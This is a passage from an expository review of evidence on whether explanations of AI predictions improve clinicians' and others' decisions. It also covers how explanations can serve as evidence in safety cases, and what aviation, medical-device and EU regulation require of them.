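Suppose a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 0.40, then sees the model's estimate of 0.80 and settles on 0.60. The nurse moved 0.20 of the 0.40 between the two estimates, so the weight given to the model's advice is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the nurse ignored the model and 1 if the nurse adopted its estimate. A high weight is desirable only when the model is right, so an explanation that raises the weight has not necessarily helped.

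A sound study compares three conditions (no AI, the prediction alone, and the prediction with an explanation) and reports results separately for correct and incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, so any display that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

A study of how people respond to incorrect AI advice needs about 1,600 independent decisions per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55%. If the AI is wrong in one case in five, participants must make about 8,000 decisions per condition to produce 1,600 with incorrect advice, unless the researchers deliberately add errors.

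Another useful control is a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases and showed the results to clinicians without telling them about the shuffling. If shuffled explanations persuade people as well as real ones do, then something other than the content of the explanations is persuading them.

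### Accuracy with and without the explanation

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether LIME helps people make better decisions with an AI. The study recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews or to answer law-school admission questions, and about 100 per condition passed the screening. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, close to people's accuracy without it. On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted influential words. The last two figures did not differ significantly. The admission questions used explanations written by experts instead of LIME, and these brought no significant improvement either.

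These participants did better than the AI alone, with or without explanations. Bansal and colleagues point out that this was rarely true in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In one study of hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, the area under the curve was 0.66 for people alone, 0.78 with the AI and its explanations, and 0.81 for the AI alone. When the AI is that much better than its users, they can improve just by agreeing with it more often.

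Medical studies that compare explanations with predictions alone have found similarly small effects. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's prediction and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations that compared parts of the image with training images. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real effect. Participants also saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

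Individual participants varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a larger study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. Adding the heatmap again made no significant difference.

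### Decisions when the model is wrong

An explanation can leave average accuracy unchanged because it helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern for beer reviews and admission questions. For book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, explanations raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, but a nurse on a ward usually doesn't get that feedback.

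*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the errors of a systematically biased model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and assessed each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 of them to see model predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

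Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations than when they worked unaided. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so on its own it doesn't show that the explanation helped.

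*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation. In the study, 623 members of the public tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM (a model-specific method), similar images with the predicted label, or an explanation written by a large language model. The table shows how AI assistance changed accuracy, in percentage points.

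| What participants saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The same, with a heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| The same, with similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| The same, with a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more often. The language model wrote its explanations to fit the AI's prediction, so even a wrong prediction came with a plausible argument for it. In one example, it described an unusual mole in terms of the warning signs of melanoma.

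Whether such an explanation is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and these effects stay the same, the net gain is

4.8a − 6.5(1 − a)

This is positive when a is above 58%, and it equals 2.9 points at the experiment's value of 83%. But if following wrong advice is four times as harmful as ignoring correct advice, the threshold rises to 84%, and the explanation does slightly more harm than good.

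Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. Without AI help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and written explanations raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not significant. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. However, the physicians were so rarely right without help that wrong advice could have influenced them without lowering their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the role of expertise, because a larger share of the students were right only when the AI was right.

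Seeing a model's internals does not necessarily help people notice its errors either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues varied how many inputs a model used and whether participants could see its internals. Participants who saw them were worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes. For a house-price experiment from this work, Bansal and colleagues report average errors of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

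The manipulations in the previous section can also deceive people. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed in a user study with domain experts that misleading explanations can make people trust a problematic black box. The study examined trust, so it does not show how many wrong decisions would have followed.

### Where explanations helped

The best recent evidence that explanations help comes from a trial on brain scans. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 participants look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan three times, in separate sessions and random order: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance and confidence,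 especially on difficult cases with bleeding.

*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians took part, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time unaided to 88%. Part of this gain comes from the prediction itself rather than the annotations.

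Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. The advice was correct on 40 scans, giving participants four times as many chances to under-rely as to over-rely, which may partly explain the result. The balance could reverse with a less accurate model. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also found that ignoring useful advice was the more common and more serious problem.

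Results for melanoma are mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and that the gain was unrelated to experience. An earlier study of 116 clinicians by Chanda and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that the most experienced benefited most from explanations, although Xu and colleagues cite it as finding no significant difference in overall performance. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier chest X-ray study by Gaube's group in which explanations helped non-specialists but not specialists. Because these findings differ, experience does not reliably predict who will benefit.

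Written reasoning has also helped doctors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases without AI or with one of three kinds of language-model output. Accuracy was 7.2% higher with step-by-step reasoning than with a plain answer, and 9.7% higher than with a list of possible diagnoses. The groups had only 23 to 30 members, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The model gave reasoning for its own diagnosis, which doctors could check, whereas in the experiment by Xu and colleagues a language model justified a different model's prediction.

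Explanations may also help people learn from an AI. Medical Xpress (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists outlined brain tumours 690 times with machine-learning assistance. Their performance could decline when a poor system gave no explanations, but explanations prevented them from learning false information. This matters for safety because the benefit appeared when the system was faulty.

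### Trust, confidence and speed

People often rate explanations highly even when their decisions do not improve. In Chanda and colleagues' 2023 melanoma study, explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. In Bansal's beer-review task, 70% of participants called the AI's assistance useful when it came with expert explanations, and 57% did when it came with only the AI's confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

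Most of the evidence on SHAP is of this kind:

- In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased trust.
- In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their rosters. Nurses who used them more were more satisfied, but nobody tested whether they understood them.
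- In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians generally rated SHAP the most understandable and actionable of three methods. They complied with the AI 86% of the time on average, which may indicate over-reliance.

Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also liked SHAP, and many said its explanations matched their clinical experience, though one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." It is risky to judge an explanation by whether it matches expectations, as data scientists did when choosing between conflicting explanations. For the ward alarm, a clinician would probably find a SHAP chart that leaves out the portable X-ray more convincing than one that shows it.

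There is less evidence on other model-agnostic methods. The 2026 review describes a study in which 118 people saw counterfactuals, LIME or a model-specific method. Counterfactuals scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts.

People's ratings of an explanation may not even show how much it influenced them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues asked intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases came with AI advice alone, and others also included feature importance. Nicolson and colleagues report that how useful the doctors rated the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. In Nicolson and colleagues' own small study, however, participants who found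 the explanations helpful tended to improve more.

Higher confidence is useful only if it goes with higher accuracy. Among the physicians studied by Xu and colleagues, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Among the public, written explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong.

Explanations have not made people noticeably faster. Nicolson's participants took an average of 17.2 seconds per image with the prediction and 19.6 seconds with the explanation, but the difference was not significant. Yesil reports that correct annotated advice in the brain-scan trial saved 1.8 seconds per scan compared with no AI, but this difference was not significant either.

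### Alternatives to a longer explanation

Whether people see an AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis may affect how much they rely on it. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders. Final accuracy was about the same, but seeing the advice first generally increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 points for physicians given written explanations. Cabitza (2023) found higher accuracy when people saw the advice first, so the better order probably depends on how accurate the AI is compared with its users.

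*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when it was wrong but confident. They did not report understanding the system better, however. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

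A ward could apply this to patients with high lactate and no portable X-ray by showing nurses how often such patients had deteriorated without an alarm. This would warn nurses about the fault even if nobody had explained it. The ward would need reliable outcome records and a definition of similarity that separates these patients from those who had an X-ray.

### Black-box methods and work outside medicine

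Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the image comparisons used by Nicolson and colleagues all depend on the model's internals. People may still respond to black-box explanations in the same way, since a reader can't easily tell a Grad-CAM heatmap from one made by RISE. But the studies don't show whether RISE, LIME or SHAP would have revealed the same faults, which depends on the method and its settings. The LIME experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives more direct evidence about black-box methods, though it involved crowd workers and text rather than clinicians and patients.

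The brain-scan result may not extend to tabular data, because an annotation on a scan can help a doctor find the bleeding whether or not it explains the model. A Shapley value for the portable X-ray doesn't help a nurse diagnose the patient. It is useful only as a warning about the model, so a trial should test whether nurses recognise the warning and act on it.

None of these experiments involved pilots, air-traffic controllers or drivers. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, and a driver may have much less time to respond. A team that wants to put explanations in a cockpit or control room should test them in a simulator at realistic speed and include some deliberately wrong advice.

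A trial of the ward alarm should also include patients for whom the alarm fails to sound when it should. Participants in most of these experiments received advice on every case, but a nurse who receives explanations only with alarms gets none for a missed patient. The trial could compare showing explanations only with alarms to a display that also shows "no portable X-ray on record, so no alarm possible" for patients with high lactate. It would mainly measure how often nurses call a doctor to the patients the model misses.

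## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case and under regulation

Before a hospital switches on the ward alarm, engineers have to argue in a safety case that it is safe enough to use. A safety case makes a main claim about a system in a particular setting, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The main claim here might be that the alarm is acceptably safe for adults on a general ward. The smaller claims might be that it catches deterioration in patients nobody has worried about yet, that it does not depend on the portable X-ray flag (P), that nurses respond to it in time, and that the ward runs the version the developer tested.

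An explanation can support the claim about P, but it is not evidence of how fast nurses respond. If a team attaches a feature-importance chart to the whole case without tying it to a claim, the reviewer has to guess which claim it is meant to support.

### A claim that one query can refute

The team can write an explanation into the case in six steps:

1. State the claim so precisely that a result could contradict it.
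2. Choose a method that changes the input named in the claim and reads the output named in the claim.
3. Fix the settings before seeing any results.
4. Write down which result would refute the claim.
5. Check the procedure itself and record how it did.
6. Report every run, including the ones that went badly.

For the X-ray flag, the entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
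| Claim | For adult ward patients, changing P and nothing else never changes whether the alarm sounds |
| Method | Submit each record twice, with P = 0 and with P = 1, and compare the alarms |
| Settings | Named model version, alarm threshold of 0.5, 3,000 patients with one record each, drawn at random by the reviewer |
| Refuting result | Any pair in which only one of the two records triggers the alarm |
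| Checks | The same test on a program with a planted dependence on P, and 100 unchanged records submitted twice |
| Files kept | Every input, score and alarm |

The claim is deliberately limited to the flag. A model could ignore P and instead use a billing code or a radiologist's report, which may carry the same information. Independence from staff concern is a separate claim, and testing it requires simultaneously changing every field that records such concern.

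Any patient with high lactate refutes the claim about P. Changing P from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40 if the patient is breathing fast and from 0.70 to 0.30 if not. The alarm stops in both cases. The team needs no statistics, because one such pair of scores is enough to refute the claim.

Suppose instead that the developer retrains the model and no alarm changes on 3,000 independent records. The 95% upper bound on the rate of change, p, is the rate at which such a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

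(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

This result supports the claim that, among patients like those in the sample, changing P alters the alarm for at most about one in 1,000, which is weaker than the original "never". If P mattered only in a group that makes up one patient in 2,000, the test would miss the whole group 22% of the time. A team worried about high lactate should therefore sample patients with high lactate, so that the bound applies to them.

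The records also have to be independent. A hospital that scores every patient every fifteen minutes can collect 3,000 records from 30 patients in about a day. If each patient's readings hardly change, the test has effectively covered only 30 cases, and the bound is nearer 9.5% than 0.1%.

The team should also decide beforehand how many changes it will tolerate, because a team that chooses its claim after seeing the result can almost always find one that passes. For example, one change in 3,000 refutes a claim of "never", but it supports a claim of "fewer than 0.2%" because the upper bound on the rate is 0.16%.

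### The same claim with a SHAP plot

Developers often summarise a model with a bar chart showing the average size of each input's SHAP values, ignoring signs. In the earlier hospital of 10,000 patients, 1,900 of the 2,000 with high lactate had a portable X-ray. If 800 of the other 8,000 also had one, and half of all patients breathe fast, the bars are 0.131 for lactate (L), 0.057 for portable X-ray (P) and 0.050 for fast breathing (B), with the hospital's own records as the background.

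P decides the alarm for every patient with high lactate and B never changes it, yet this chart shows them as about equally important. The chart describes the score rather than the alarm, and it averages over thousands of patients for whom P makes no difference, so the height of P's bar can't confirm or refute the claim about the alarm.

The chart still belongs in the safety case's record of how the team looked for hazards. A developer who hadn't considered portable X-rays might notice P on the chart and write the claim that the queries then refute.

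After the claim fails, the developer might retrain the model without P. The list of inputs then proves that the model does not use the flag, which leaves only the question about other traces of staff concern. Passing the test would not make the alarm safe, because a model that never sounds the alarm would also pass.

### What aviation and device regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on explanations. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) separates the explanations that engineers, certifiers and investigators need from those that pilots and controllers need during operation. The applicant lists who needs an explanation and what for, then identifies and documents methods that meet those needs. The goals include finding residual bias and showing the "absence of unintended behaviours", which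 is a negative claim like the one about P.

EASA leaves the choice of methods to the applicant. Its paper mentions local approximation and saliency maps only as illustrations for image networks, citing *CoDANN II*, a report EASA wrote with the company Daedalean. The paper describes explanation as "impractical" without assurance of the training process. It also calls for recordings from which an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident.

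The binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA also told Halldale that, for now, safety-related systems are not allowed to keep learning in operation. Evidence from queries therefore stays valid until the next documented update, when the team has to repeat the tests. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical use.

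In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the American regulator, the FAA, is also still developing its guidance.

EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in September that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone verifies its outputs fully and independently. If people rely on the outputs without such checks, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, a safety team could use explanation software such as SHAP freely to look for hazards, as long as it confirmed each lead with queries. To rely on a SHAP value directly, the team would first have to show that the software and its settings give the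 right answer.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers what a manufacturer should submit, including the device's labelling, a risk assessment, a description of the data and model, performance validation and monitoring plans, and it has an appendix on transparency. In July 2026 the FDA still marked the document as a draft and "not for implementation". The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's agenda, which is for guidance the agency will publish as resources permit.

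The guidance would not bind manufacturers even in its final version. The FDA uses "should" for recommendations and accepts other approaches that satisfy the law, so such guidance cannot make any explanation method compulsory. A manufacturer of the ward alarm could submit the paired queries on P, but would have to argue for their relevance either way.

### Standards and European law

International standards are similarly open. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, describes methods that "can be used" to meet different people's needs for explanation (ISO, 2025, scope statement) and covers how to evaluate explanations. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends the industry's existing safety standards to components that use AI and calls for an assurance argument. A carmaker could use an explanation as evidence in that argument, much as the hospital team did above.

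The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for high-risk systems, which Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) summarise in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. Providers must document a system's design, logic and performance. Under Articles 13 and 14, they must also give instructions to the organisations that use it, covering its limits, how to interpret its output and human oversight. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. None of these articles names SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method.

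Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. A ward alarm that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so the patients it monitors would not get the right to an explanation unless the alarm also fits an entry in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, so its duty may not have been postponed, and an organisation that uses an Annex III system should check the amended text.

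Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which methods suit each article. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and completeness, and combined the ratings into a compliance score for each article. ChatGPT supplied the first estimates, and the three researchers changed all of them after reading the literature. They warn that the scores are not proof of compliance.

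The ratings also apply to methods in general, while a safety case depends on one explanation produced with particular settings. SHAP gets the top mark for leaving out only irrelevant features. Yet it gives the portable X-ray feature, P, a value of zero when the background data contain only patients with portable X-rays, even though the ward-alarm model uses P. Anchors get the lowest mark for stability, but the anchor "no portable X-ray, so no alarm" is exactly true of the same model.

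Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would be appropriate under the AI Act, because their theorems show how little such explanations reveal about a complex model. This is a serious objection to using a list of SHAP values as the "main elements of the decision". The objection is weaker against a direct answer about one person's case, because that answer requires no inference about the rest of the model.

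The EU Court of Justice has suggested that it might be enough to explain an automated decision by telling the person affected how far different data would have changed the result. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, an Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The credit agency has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, which personal data it used and how.

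That is a counterfactual, or a series of queries that change one input at a time. The ruling does not specify which software to use or which changes the agency should report. The agency's report could therefore be accurate but incomplete, as in the ward alarm example, where a true statement about lactate can leave out the X-ray.

This GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions, and a nurse normally decides how to respond to the ward alarm. But the boundary is not always clear. In an earlier case described in Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, the Court found that a credit score can itself be a decision if a company relies heavily on it when dealing with the customer.

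European law also partly settles whether an outsider can see more than the model's answers. In C-203/22, the Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can obtain the documentation and the training and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks were insufficient. A hospital or patient has no such power and would need to get access by contract or through an authority.

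### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should avoid most of these difficulties by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person relying on it usually can't tell which.

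Her second argument is that black-box models are often no more accurate than simple ones. She finds little difference between complex and simple models on tabular data with meaningful features, once the data have been prepared well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary American tool for predicting reoffending that can use more than 100 items of information. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately.

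Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The ward alarm supports her position. Its formula fits on one line, and anyone who knows that the alarm triggers at 0.5 can see that it will never go off for a patient without a portable X-ray. But the formula shows only what the model does with P. To recognize that this is dangerous, the reader also has to know why staff order portable X-rays, and that knowledge has to come from the ward. Seeing a model's workings can also make people worse at catching its large errors, as the house-price experiments found.

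McDermid and colleagues reply that readable models are less powerful than many alternatives and might not perform well enough for some tasks. For example, they doubt that a driver could use an explanation from a self-driving car in the moment. A more powerful model might be justified in that case if investigators can still explain its behaviour after an incident.

This reply is strongest for images and signals. A weighted sum of a million pixels has a simple form, but no person could read it, and a short list of rules about single pixels would recognise very little. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and it reports accuracy close to that of conventional networks. The comparisons give a radiologist something concrete to disagree with. But the network still determines what counts as similar, and it may match two X-rays by contrast when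 the radiologist assumes it matched them by the shape of a shadow.

A hospital that licenses a sepsis model cannot rewrite it, and the first Epic model was opaque even though it was only a weighted sum. The hospital can still apply Rudin's proposal when choosing a model to buy. It can ask the vendor to disclose the formula, or fit a short readable model to its own records and compare the two on the patients who matter most. If the readable model does as well, the hospital has little reason to accept a black box. If it misses patients that the vendor's model catches, the hospital can decide whether the extra detections are worth the risk of hidden faults in the vendor's model.

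Anyone who wants to use a black-box model to predict from a table of clinical measurements should therefore have to justify that choice. For images, interpretable models are less mature, so the safety case has to rely more on tests of the model's behaviour.

### Validation as the main evidence

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) would put those tests first for any model. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that present methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap for pneumonia may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a texture no doctor would notice. Doctors then tend to assume that the network used the feature they would have looked for.

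Ghassemi and colleagues compare AI with medicines. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades with only a partial understanding of how it works, because trials had shown it was safe and effective. They want models held to the same standard, with thorough validation on varied groups of patients, ideally in trials. They would keep explanations for developers and auditors looking for faults in a model as a whole. The mixed results of the clinician trials, in which explanations often added little to the prediction alone, support this view.

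But validation can also miss serious failures. Suppose that all 2,000 patients with high lactate in the hospital above deteriorate, and nobody else does. The ward alarm catches the 1,900 who had a portable X-ray and misses the 100 who did not, who are the patients the hospital bought it for. Its sensitivity is still 95%, with no false alarms, and few reviewers would reject a model with those figures.

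Splitting the results by P shows the failure immediately, but someone has to think to do it. A SHAP chart or a counterfactual can suggest the split, paired queries can confirm that the model depends on P, and validation then measures how many patients the model misses as a result. Dutta and colleagues used similar reasoning when they scored the second Epic model only on predictions made before staff had ordered a lactate test.

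The validation does not need many patients. If a corrected alarm catches 29 out of 29 deteriorating patients who have high lactate and no portable X-ray, the hospital can be 95% confident that the alarm's sensitivity for such patients is above 90%. The 29 must be an unselected sample, and the hospital must determine who deteriorated without relying on the alarm.

The comparison with medicines is also limited because paracetamol works in much the same way in every hospital, whereas the link between a portable X-ray and deterioration depends on local habits. If the hospital bought fewer portable machines and only half of the patients with high lactate were X-rayed at the bedside, the original alarm's sensitivity would fall from 95% to 50%, even though the model and the patients' illness had not changed. A hospital should therefore monitor how often P equals 1 after deployment, as EASA asks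 applicants to monitor the distribution of a system's inputs, and repeat the validation when that share changes.
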